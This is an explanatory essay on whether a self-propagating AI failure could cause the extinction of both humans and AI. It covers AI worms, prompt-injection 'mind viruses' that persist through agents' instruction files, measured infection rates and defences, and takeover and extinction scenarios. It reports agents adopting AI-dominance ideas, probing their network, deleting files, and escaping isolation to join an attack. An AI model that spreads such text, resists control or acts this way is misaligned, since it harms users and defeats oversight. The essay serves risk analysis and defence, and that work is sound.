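# Could a self-propagating AI failure cause the extinction of humans and AI systems alike?

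## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

A self-propagating failure is a fault in an AI system that causes the same fault in other systems, which then pass it on. The question is whether such a failure could cause joint extinction, meaning that it kills every human and puts a permanent end to all working AI systems.

Researchers have shown spread between AI systems, but nobody has shown the later steps that would lead to extinction, and most of those steps haven't been tested in experiments. In controlled tests, ideas have passed from one AI system to another through ordinary messages, and an AI-driven program has copied itself from computer to computer. A related incident, which no outsider started, happened in July 2026 outside any planned test of spread. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,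 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that the company OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### What an AI system consists of

Most of the systems in question run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple units in which each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Developers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, software runs the network on enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights after each error. The result is, in effect, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Some companies keep their weights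 on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for download, which makes the model "open-weight", and then have no practical way to recall the copies.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but its context changes. The context is all the text the model works from as it produces its next words. It usually begins with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from whoever set the system up, followed by requests, documents and the model's own earlier output. When a session ends, the software usually discards the context, and the next session starts from the same weights with an empty one.

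The meaning of "infection" depends on whether the problem is in a model's context or its weights. A bad instruction in the context affects one session and disappears when that session ends, unless something saves it first. A flaw in the weights is present in every session on every machine that runs the model.

An agent is a language model that someone has given tools, a memory and a task, and that acts over many steps without a person approving each one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the software that connects the model to its tools scaffolding. The model produces a command as text, such as one to open a file or search the web. The scaffolding carries out the command and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to produce its next command. The definition of an agent in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research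 Priorities* (2026) includes handing tasks to other agents, which is how a single agent becomes part of a population.

An agent's memory is often just a text file. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a team of six agents for thirty turns each. Five of the agents took subtasks from a shared queue on one software project, worked in the same files, could send each other private messages, and had a memory file to write in. The sixth had an idea planted in its system prompt and could only send messages. At the end, the experimenters warned the agents that their context would be wiped and gave them one last turn to write in memory. An idea that an agent writes down then can outlast the wipe, because a later session can load the file back into its context.

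### Three ways for a fault to reach many systems

Agents interact in several ways. They exchange messages, and companies have begun to publish common formats for doing so. Bengio and colleagues mention Google's Agent2Agent protocol, along with Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Agents also read and write the same files and databases and call the same tools. Agents with no link between them may still depend on one supplier, because they run the same model or rent computing from the same company.

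Ordinary errors already travel along such links. Bengio and colleagues describe a system for reviewing research literature in which a lead agent divides a question among other agents. A mistake in one agent's output can end up in the work of the rest. This becomes a self-propagating failure only when the agent that receives the error causes the same error in other agents, which then cause it in still others.

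Messages are one way that can happen. A piece of text enters an agent's context and makes the agent send the text, or the gist of it, to other agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea or goal that spreads this way a mind virus. Saying that an agent has "adopted" one describes only its output, meaning that the agent argues for the idea, records it in memory and passes it on. The payload is whatever else the idea makes the agent do. In one test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the payload was a harmless devotion to whales, but it could also be sabotage. The model's weights don't change, so deleting the text from every context and file that holds it should in principle remove the virus. They rate the danger as real but limited for now.

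A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, and an AI worm uses an AI model to do this without human help. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that devised a new approach for each machine and ran open-weight models on the machines it had already taken over. They tested it on an isolated, deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines. Across fifteen week-long runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Guan and colleagues point out that the worm needs no commercial AI service, so a company cannot stop it by cutting off a customer's access to a model. The worm does need hardware, however. In its account of a later test by Anthropic, UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could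 Spread Over the Internet* (2026) explains that breaking into a device is not enough, because the model must also run on it.

Many systems can also fail together without any contact. If a thousand companies use the same flawed model, all of them have the flaw. If a supplier's service stops, so does everything that cannot work without it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. It is not self-propagating, since no system infects another, but it matters here because it can affect as many systems as an infection would, and all at once. Cutting the links between systems, the obvious defence against a worm or a mind virus, does not help against a flaw that every system had from the start. Evidence on this route is limited. Bengio and colleagues expect that agents built on the same model or tools may fail in correlated ways, but found few documented cases in deployed systems.

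The routes can combine. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some models took up harmful ideas that others ignored, so in a varied population an idea stops spreading where it reaches models that ignore it. This doesn't happen if the whole population runs on one susceptible model. Whether an infection grows or dies out depends on how many new hosts each infected host produces on average, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number.

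### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

Discussions of AI catastrophe tend to conflate several outcomes. Human extinction is the death of every human; an event that left a few thousand people alive would not qualify, although it might lead to extinction later. Civilisational collapse is the loss of the institutions and industry that sustain modern society, with survivors. Permanent loss of human control means that people live on, perhaps in comfort, but never again have any real say in the direction of their civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that none of these outcomes implies another, because they require different things.

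An AI failure might bring down an industrial society just by breaking a few services that the others depend on. To kill everyone, the damage would have to reach people who never relied much on those services, and keep reaching them after the machines that started it had lost power. Proof that an AI fault could black out a continent for a year would therefore be strong evidence that such a fault could cause collapse, but only slight evidence that it could cause extinction.

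Permanent loss of control to AI systems requires those systems to keep running, whereas joint extinction requires all of them to stop permanently. A worldwide outage would not be enough if anyone were left to restart the machines. Human extinction would not be enough either if AI were self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain its own power, hardware and supply chains without people. Evidence that AI was approaching self-sufficiency would therefore make permanent loss of control more likely, and make it less likely that AI systems would perish along with humans.

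### A malfunction needs no goal

Much of the argument about AI and extinction concerns takeover by a system that works against human control. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they write, the systems must be able to undermine control and tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

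A malfunction is the failure of a system to work as its developer or user intended, and it need not involve a goal. The experts' disagreement over takeover therefore has little bearing on a runaway fault. For instance, an argument that AI will never scheme against people doesn't rule out a fault that involves no scheming.

The absence of a goal makes a malfunction more likely to cause joint extinction in one way and less likely in another. A system that pursued its own survival would have reason to keep the power stations running, at least until it could manage without the people who run them. A fault has no goal to stop it from wrecking the hardware it depends on, so it is the better candidate for ending people and machines together. But a fault that merely spreads is poorly suited to killing the last survivors. It doesn't search for people it has missed or respond to their defences, as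 an adversary bent on killing everyone could, and it stops where the conditions for spreading stop.

The distinction is less clear in actual cases. An agent that has adopted a mind virus is malfunctioning from its owner's point of view, but it may now be working towards a goal. One of the ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested was the dominance of AI systems over humans. People can also start a failure on purpose. In The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says the biggest current threat is human attackers who use AI to improve their hacks, not AI systems going rogue. A deliberate release becomes a self-propagating failure if it continues after the person who released it can no longer direct or recall it.

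### The chain in five links

The claim that a self-propagating AI failure could cause the extinction of both humans and AI systems consists of five smaller claims, each of which assumes that the ones before it have come true.

1. Spread: a fault passes between AI systems, or strikes many of them through something they share, until it affects a large part of the whole.
2. Failed containment: the people responsible do not manage to isolate, repair or switch off the affected systems in time.
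3. Infrastructure collapse: power, water, food supply and communications fail and stay down. Part of this may be a cascade, in which the failure of one part overloads or disables the parts that depend on it.
4. Human extinction: the collapse and its consequences kill everyone, including people who live far from any network.
5. End of the AI systems: the remaining machines stop for want of power, repair and spare parts, and nothing ever restarts them.

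Each link needs its own evidence because each depends on different kinds of facts. Tests on agents provide evidence about spread. Containment depends largely on how people design networks and who has the authority to shut things down. The collapse of infrastructure depends on grids and pumps, human extinction on food, disease and geography, and the end of the machines on how long chips and power stations last unattended. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) similarly argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a systemic risk always belongs to a particular domain. They suggest that a pandemic and a new computer virus may share a structure that occurs nowhere else. They open with the example of a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid that blacks out a wide area and brings society to a halt, but they attach no estimate to it and say research on such risks is just beginning.

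A little probability shows what the chain demands. Write S for spread, C for failed containment, I for infrastructure collapse, H for human extinction and A for the end of the AI systems. The chance of the whole sequence is then

P(S) × P(C given S) × P(I given S and C) × P(H given S, C and I) × P(A given S, C, I and H).

If each of the five factors were one half, the product would be 1/32, or about 3 per cent. If the chance of extinction after an infrastructure collapse were one in ten thousand, the product could be no higher than that, even if laboratory results showed that spread was certain. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

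The "given" in each factor matters because a fault that had already defeated containment across the world would be exceptionally bad, and more likely than the average fault to wreck infrastructure. Multiplying the odds for everyday failures would therefore be a mistake. The product also covers only this one sequence. A failure that reached people through weapons, for example, might kill on a huge scale without first bringing down the power grid, and would need its own calculation.

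## The extinction scenarios that have been proposed

Researchers have described several ways AI might end humanity, but none of the scenarios below explicitly involves a spreading fault that kills every human and leaves no working machines. Two of them, both from a 2018 catalogue of AI catastrophes, come close. In most of the others, the AI systems outlive people, or the scenario stops at collapse or loss of control.

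Most of these scenarios are stories, not forecasts. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote the ones in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?" Readers can check such a story for missing steps, but it isn't evidence of how likely each step is.

### Faults that pass between machines

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes the scenario closest to a self-propagating failure. In it, a computer virus uses narrow AI, which may be superhuman at one kind of task but lacks general human intelligence. The virus adapts to many kinds of hardware and tricks people into installing it. A state might build it to attack an enemy's infrastructure, and it might later affect the whole world, perhaps by accident. Many such viruses might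 also appear at about the same time.

Infected machines, such as military drones, cars, home robots and chemical factories, could then kill people directly. Or the computers behind power, transport and food production could stop, and the resulting collapse would cause famine. Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to a multicellular organism, in which a very small intervention can kill every cell. This comparison assumes that people depend on civilisation as completely as a liver cell depends on the body, but a farming household may well outlast the state it belongs to.

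Turchin and Denkenberger think a virus that affected only one of the areas they list, such as civilian infrastructure or military robots, would not cause extinction. In their view, a global catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or the end of civilisation, becomes possible if a virus infects almost all computerised systems and someone has programmed it to do as much damage as it can. They mention extinction specifically when discussing an attack that takes over billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots. An ordinary malfunction meets none of these conditions, and the billions of robots don't exist yet. If the viruses developed gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems, but a sudden breakthrough or a synchronised attack would leave no time for either.

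They don't say what happens to the virus after the catastrophe, but they do write that narrow AI depends mainly on humans. If so, a virus that killed everyone would lose the machines it ran on as the power failed, and humans and AI would both go extinct. This conclusion is inferred from their premises, and they don't state it themselves. Only the spreading part of the story has become less speculative since 2018, now that Guan and colleagues have built their AI worm.

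*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) also describes infection between AI systems. It sorts 32 kinds of AI malfunction into a scheme modelled on psychiatric diagnosis. One of them, "contagious misalignment syndrome", is the rapid, virus-like spread of misalignment among connected systems. Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what people intend. A harmful mind virus would be an example of the syndrome, which Watson and Hessami place in one of the two groups of malfunction they rate most dangerous.

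The rating rests on judgement. Their article does not explain how the contagion would kill anyone and leaves modelling its spread to future work. To test whether people could use the scheme consistently, they asked twelve colleagues to match twenty short case descriptions to diagnoses. On average, the colleagues chose the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time. But each case came with only three possible diagnoses, and contagious misalignment was never one of them.

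AI systems can also trigger one another without any infection. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, states hand their border defences to AI systems that each command tens of millions of drones, with hard-coded "red lines" that trigger an attack. When one side crosses a line, the other side's fleet retaliates too forcefully and crosses a more serious one, and the exchange grows into a world war that kills almost everyone. Leaders find it hard to call the machines off, and trying makes them look weak. This resembles a self-propagating failure because each overreaction causes another in the opposing system, although every drone is following its orders. The drones keep fighting as people die out, and because automation has by then taken over much of mining and manufacturing, the machines wouldn't necessarily stop once the people were gone.

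### Failures of systems that people depend on

A fault can cause global harm without spreading between systems if everyone relies on the system where it starts. Turchin and Denkenberger consider the failure of a singleton, by which they mean a single AI that has taken over running the world. If it halts, everything it controls stops too, which might include critical infrastructure, brain implants and the world's protection against other AIs. They argue that the more advanced the singleton is, the more dangerous its failure would be.

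The cause could be very small, such as a stray radioactive decay that flips one bit in a central computer, or a bug the AI introduces while rewriting its own code. The AI might also conclude that no goal can be justified and stop acting. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that self-replicating units could also arise inside the AI and disable it. As a precedent, they cite Eurisko, an early program they call the first self-improving AI, and say that a self-replicating rule disabled it.

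This is the only one of these scenarios in which the AI fails first and people die as a result. It still falls short of joint extinction, because Turchin and Denkenberger don't claim that everyone would die, and robots that the singleton had directed might keep working without supervision, start wars, or evolve into a new superintelligence. They consider a halt at this late stage improbable, and a superhuman AI might well have designed a way to recover from most bugs. No such AI exists today. Many companies now supply the world's AI, and a decentralised arrangement should resist bugs better, though Turchin and Denkenberger think it would be more prone to wars between AIs.

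In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, describes a breakdown that does not require a single dominant AI. In the second part of the post, automated systems have spread through the economy and the military, and some of them behave well only because doing so gains them influence. Systems that tend to gain power and multiply become common unless developers remove them. People fix the small failures they notice, so no medium-sized failures occur to alarm them. Society eventually relies on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together.

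A local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, then causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures make the disturbance bigger, so more systems face conditions unlike those they met in training and fail as well. The failures spread through these changed conditions rather than passing directly from one system to another. Meanwhile, the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave well, since nobody can correct them.

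In the comments under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers were concluding that no robot armies take over. Christiano conceded that he had been unclear about the end state, but he stood by his descriptions of it, in which military leaders might give an order and find it ignored, or society might collapse totally. If the machines control military force, they keep running. A total collapse might end them, but Christiano doesn't argue that it would kill every human. His median expectation in 2019 was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he wasn't predicting either outcome.

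### Machines that carry on without people

In some scenarios the AI systems never break down. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies that use it gain an advantage, so their competitors have to adopt it too. The software soon replaces the managers, and then other software and robots replace nearly everyone else. The automated companies trade among themselves in materials, construction, power and manufacturing until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

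For a while people benefit from this, because the companies sell them goods at very low prices. That also makes it hard to show in court that the companies are doing any harm. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing, and they gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

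Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, the software replaces managers first; in another, it replaces engineers first; and in the third, the banks automate quickly enough to keep up. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to continue whichever companies or AI systems carry out each step. Shutting down one company would achieve little, because competitors would take over its role. This makes the production web as hard to stop as an epidemic, although it spreads because companies choose to buy a product that works.

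Critch's story ends in extinction because he assumes, in addition to competition, that the software's true objectives are opaque leftovers of its early training that nobody has matched to human survival. A company whose software really served its shareholders could automate just as fully and compete just as well, but it would have no reason to use up the air they breathe.

The unintended branch of Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy reaches a similar end through law and politics. They classify "omnicides" by who, if anyone, intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. In the unintended case, language models take over business correspondence, humanoid robots become common, and some countries grant robots legal rights. By 2030 the robots are joining the workforce in their own right, and they soon become the world's main producers and consumers and a majority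 of its voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and farming ends. The robots kill the people who resist by force, and most of the others starve within a few years, while the machine economy continues.

Critch and Tsimerman count an event as an omnicide if it kills all or almost all humans, which is a looser standard than extinction. They introduce the unintended scenario as one that kills everybody, but the story ends with the deaths of "most remaining humans". In their story about institutions, a robotics company at war with its government releases a biological weapon, and most people also end up dead.

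Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned about extinction for about two decades, pictures a superintelligent AI killing everyone at once. This scenario involves no spreading fault, and the AI has prepared beforehand to survive. Turchin and Denkenberger, drawing on his work, describe how an AI that had escaped its makers would hide, improve itself, and acquire robots and other resources until it could overcome human defences. In the best-known example, the AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it uses human bodies for their atoms. The AI survives because it no longer needs people, which is also the usual reply to the objection that killing everyone would cut off its power supply. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI could gain from keeping people alive, so it is less likely to kill them just for their atoms than earlier writers thought.

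### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | What starts it | How it spreads | What kills people | What becomes of the AI systems | How far the authors take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger: narrow-AI virus | A cyberweapon, or many viruses at once | Infection of many kinds of hardware | Hijacked machines, or famine after infrastructure fails | Not stated; they would probably stop, since narrow AI depends on people | Collapse, or extinction in the worst case |
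| Turchin and Denkenberger: halt of a singleton | A bug, a hardware error, an internal virus or a philosophical impasse | Everything the AI controls stops with it | Loss of essential services; possibly unsupervised robots | The central AI halts; some robots may carry on | Global catastrophe, with no claim that everyone dies |
| Christiano: cascade of automation failures | A war, disaster or cyberattack | Each failure disturbs the conditions other systems work in | Social collapse, or force under AI control | They keep running if they hold power; unclear if society collapses | Collapse or loss of control |
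| Watson and Hessami: contagious misalignment | A system that fails to filter out a harmful idea | Contact between connected systems | Not stated | Not stated | Spread between AI systems |
| Critch and Tsimerman: drone war | An automated attack over a border violation | Retaliation | War | They go on fighting | Death of almost all humans |
| Critch: production web | Profitable management software | Competition between companies | Loss of farmland, water and oxygen | They carry on | Human extinction |
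| Critch and Tsimerman: unintended omnicide | Useful software and robots | Adoption by businesses, then legal rights | Starvation, pollution and suppression of revolts | They carry on | Death of all or almost all humans |
| Yudkowsky: everyone dies at once | A superintelligent AI with the wrong goal | No fault spreads; the AI gathers resources | A deliberate attack | They survive | Human extinction |

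Only the two scenarios from Turchin and Denkenberger could plausibly end in joint extinction, and both depend on further assumptions. The virus would have to kill everyone. The singleton's halt would also have to kill everyone, and the remaining robots would have to wear out before anything restarted the system.

The table also shows why it is hard to construct a convincing scenario for joint extinction. The production web and Yudkowsky's AI can both outlast the last human because their machines already supply themselves. A virus that depends on human power stations may well stop running when civilisation collapses, but probably before it has killed everyone. For both humans and AI systems to die out, the machines must be capable enough to reach everybody but still unable to maintain themselves.

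That combination is possible, because armed robots could be everywhere years before anyone built a factory that could make them without human workers. Turchin and Denkenberger's billions of infected robots might fit that description. Their "young AI" might too. It is only slightly more capable than people, and it is short of time because its owners or a rival AI may shut it down. They expect such an AI to choose crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a simple biological weapon. If it misjudged what it needed, it could kill the people who kept it running, though Turchin and Denkenberger don't draw this conclusion themselves.

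People might also do some of the damage themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger suppose that governments hunting an escaped AI might shut down the internet, turn off electricity worldwide or even launch nuclear strikes. These attempts at containment could bring down infrastructure that the AI had left alone. None of the scenarios in the table develops this possibility, though it would apply equally to a mindless fault and a scheming AI.

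There may be other routes that nobody has written down. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that AI could go wrong in too many separate ways for one story to account for most of the probability. He also worried that readers tend to remember a vivid story as the main thing to fear. Turchin and Denkenberger think their several dozen scenarios probably leave out some of the most serious ones.

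### What published probabilities cover

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and introduced a wide audience to p(doom), a number AI researchers had long discussed among themselves. It is a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people who give a figure mean literal extinction by doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains.

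Two of the figures Axios reports are explicitly about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction.

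The other figures are even further apart. Axios reports that Elon Musk puts the probability of doom at around 20 per cent and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Estimates that differ this much can't come from a shared method, and Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

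None of these estimates is specific to a self-propagating failure. The fears behind them, according to Axios, are that people will use AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, that AI systems will deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and that AI will improve itself faster than anyone can follow. The list also includes AI copying itself, but as a way for an uncontrolled AI to avoid being stopped. Such an AI would presumably survive the people it killed. Christiano's latest statement, which Axios also quotes, is about this kind of AI too. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die".

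The estimates do at least set a ceiling. Let E be human extinction caused by AI, and J be joint extinction caused by a self-propagating failure. Every case of J is also a case of E, so

P(J) = P(E) × P(J given E), which cannot be more than P(E).

Anyone who accepts Hinton's range therefore can't consistently put J above 20 per cent. Hubinger's figure doesn't give an upper limit, because "over 10 per cent" is a minimum. A more precise estimate of J would require P(J given E), the share of AI-caused extinctions in which a spreading fault is the cause and the AI systems are destroyed too. P(J given E) would presumably be low for anyone whose main fear is a capable AI that escapes control and keeps itself running. Neither the people Axios quotes nor the scenario writers give a figure for it, and Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probability of each risk to future work.

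## Instructions and goals that spread between agents by message

A language model receives its owner's instructions, web pages and messages from other agents in the same context, and nothing in its basic design makes it treat them differently. If a message contains an instruction, including one to pass the message on, the model may follow it as though the owner had given it. Security researchers call such a planted instruction a prompt injection.

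### How a message becomes a standing instruction

Such an instruction has to be saved in a file to outlast the session. Many agents now run on software like OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, which keeps the agent's standing instructions in text files and loads them into the system prompt at the start of each session. The agent can usually edit those files, and any instruction added to them is loaded every time with the same authority as the owner's words. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) restarted infected OpenClaw agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the planted text was still in the file at the end of every trial.

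Papadopoulos and colleagues found that when an agent had saved a mind virus in the file that feeds its system prompt, the virus infected the next agent in 55 per cent of attempts. When the virus was in some other file, the figure was 17 per cent, mostly because the agent never mentioned it in the next session. Malicious text can also spread through shared memory, which anyone monitoring only the messages would miss. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a poisoned entry in one agent's private memory can move into memory that a whole group uses, and so influence an agent that never saw the original message.

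The first demonstrations date from 2024. Morris II, built by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, was a self-copying prompt that spread between AI email assistants. Agent Smith, by Xiangming Gu and colleagues, used an image instead, and the paper's title claims that a single image could "jailbreak" a million agents, bypassing their safety training. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in both cases the memory system stored incoming content word for word or pixel for pixel. The software did the copying, so no agent had to be persuaded of anything.

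### An idea planted in a coding team

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether persuasion alone was enough to spread an idea through a team of six coding agents. They planted one of four ideas, two benign (the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems) and two harmful (world dominance by one country and the dominance of AI over humans). An automated search refined the wording of each idea by rewriting it over several generations and keeping the versions that spread best. The results therefore apply to ideas engineered to spread and don't show how often such an idea would arise by accident.

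The experimenters had another language model score each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3. They counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, which required a clear argument for the idea. They had also considered judging the full transcripts or questioning the agents afterwards, but found these methods noisy. The memory test can miss infections. DeepSeek V3.2 never wrote the AI-welfare idea into its memory, apparently because it was bad at using the file and not because it resisted the idea.

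The benign ideas spread in all the models that could use their memory properly. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but it never took hold in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run with the whale idea, a team of Haiku agents wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. In a run with the AI-dominance idea, Gemini agents dropped their work, wrote manifestos and created scripts to keep the text in place. They also probed the network they were running on, but that happened in only 1 of 20 trials. Infected agents much more often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined.

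Much of this spread came directly from the first agent, which could message everyone. When the experimenters let it contact only one teammate, the idea often reached that teammate and went no further. A team of six can therefore look thoroughly infected even though the newly infected agents have hardly spread the idea themselves.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested spread from host to host. Each agent had its own isolated computer, an empty memory file and OpenClaw's default file of standing instructions. Two agents exchanged messages over ten turns each, and then the software wiped their contexts. If the new agent was infected, it restarted with only its files and met a fresh agent. This process continued for up to ten meetings, or "hops". Following every branch would have meant simulating an exponentially growing population, so Papadopoulos and colleagues ran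 a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them among the latest infected agents. The proportion of new agents infected at each hop estimates the chance of transmission at that hop. In most of these tests, an agent counted as infected if another model judged that its files contained the idea and would lead it to spread the idea after restarting.

The ideas from the coding team did poorly here. Some failed to infect even one new agent, and others lasted ten hops but lost most of their content. The search also developed new versions on the chain itself, and these did better. A few kept their ideology mostly intact for ten hops, but many did not. One text about AI supremacy became a plan to maintain a framework until humans decided what it was for, and a text about American dominance became a note about depending on Linux.

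This drift has two causes. Agents retell the idea in their own words, and their versions tend to become easier for other agents to accept. The idea also merges with an agent's existing instructions, such as being helpful. Agents passed the idea on no less often as its original content faded, so an idea can keep spreading long after it has stopped meaning what its creator intended. Drift is therefore a serious obstacle to spreading a harmful idea through a large population, although texts that agents copied word for word drifted much less.

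Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried four texts meant to make agents write an advert for a cryptocurrency, secretly mark files in a code project, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread along the chain at fairly steady rates on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, though some agents inspected the script and didn't run it. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, failed completely on Haiku and had some success on Gemini.

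### Which agents resist

Harmful text spreads less well because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. It has to get past that training in every new agent, and a single refusal ends that branch of the spread. A harmless idea, such as one about whales, does not face this obstacle. The protection can fail when the model does not recognise the harm. Haiku never passed on a harmful ideology in the chain, but it did pass on the instruction to delete files when the text made deletion look useful.

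Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune in the chain. Even the first agent, which had the text in its own standing instructions, deleted it and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instruction file was blank. Both models treated self-replication as harmful, regardless of the payload. More capable models tended to be more resistant, but GPT-5.4 was an exception. It had rejected AI dominance in the coding team, yet it was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku to the texts about actions.

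The spread also depended on the agents' tasks and instructions. Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mainly because they continued their leftover work and did not mention the texts. Agents with blank instruction files were easier to infect. Infections fell when the opening prompt described the meeting as part of a social network, because agents then trusted the messages less.

The most effective defence was one short paragraph in the agent's standing instructions, warning that some agents carried ideas that spread themselves and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. With this warning, none of the four action texts spread. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues then used Haiku to search for texts that could spread despite the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none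 had spread beyond the first hop.

The warning may have worked because every text that spread well in these experiments contained an explicit request to be passed on, and the warning was about that request. Its success is weaker evidence that it would work against text that spreads in some other way.

### A test on widely used software

Zhang and colleagues tested a worm, called ClawWorm in an earlier version of their paper, on unmodified OpenClaw software in an isolated network. It could reach an agent through a direct message, a web page or an add-on from a public marketplace. An attempt counted as successful only if the worm's text got into the agent's settings, its payload ran after a restart, and the agent then passed it on during an ordinary conversation. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63 per cent succeeded. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent for MiniMax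 M2.5. These rates include up to three attempts on each agent. For DeepSeek V3.2, the extra attempts raised the rate from 54 per cent to 78 per cent.

Warnings worked much less well here. Zhang and colleagues took three levels of security advice from instructions that OpenClaw users had published and tested them on four of the models. The worm's success rate was 65 per cent with no warning, 55 per cent with general advice to be careful, and 37 per cent with the strictest advice, which told agents never to change their own settings at an outsider's request. The warning and the worm often ended up in the same file, where the model gave them equal weight.

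The *AgentWorm* results don't necessarily contradict the near-total immunity that Papadopoulos and colleagues found. Their warning described self-spreading requests directly, and their hardest test used only Haiku, which none of the *AgentWorm* trials included. The marketplace add-ons also avoided the suspicion that a message from a stranger might arouse. But given the difference in results, the finding that a short warning gives immunity has so far been shown only for one warning and a few models.

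Controls outside the model were more reliable. When Zhang and colleagues confined the agent's tools to a sandbox, a sealed environment that discards file changes at the end of a session, no attempt succeeded. Blocking only the commands that the payload needed helped less, because agents kept spreading the text without any visible sign. OpenClaw already includes the sandbox, but the researchers found 82 readable configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none switched it on. Published files may not represent all users, and many were templates, but the result suggests that an effective defence can be available and still protect few agents.

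### Traits that spread without being mentioned

A warning about suspicious requests can't help if the message contains none. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied whether one agent could influence others without people or filters noticing. The method is related to subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits. Here the influence passed through conversation rather than training.

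Researchers arranged six agents in a line and told the first to favour a particular three-digit number. In the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that number raised the chance of naming a certain animal, such as a lion, as a favourite. Each agent talked about the number to the next, and the researchers discarded the rare conversations in which either agent mentioned the animal. Afterwards, the first agent named the animal 427 times as often as it had before, averaged over ten such numbers. The sixth agent named it about three times as often as before.

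Even random numbers changed the agents' answers, so the fairer comparison is between the chosen numbers and random ones. In that comparison, the effect was still statistically significant for nearly all of the ten animals tested at the third agent, but for only three at the sixth.

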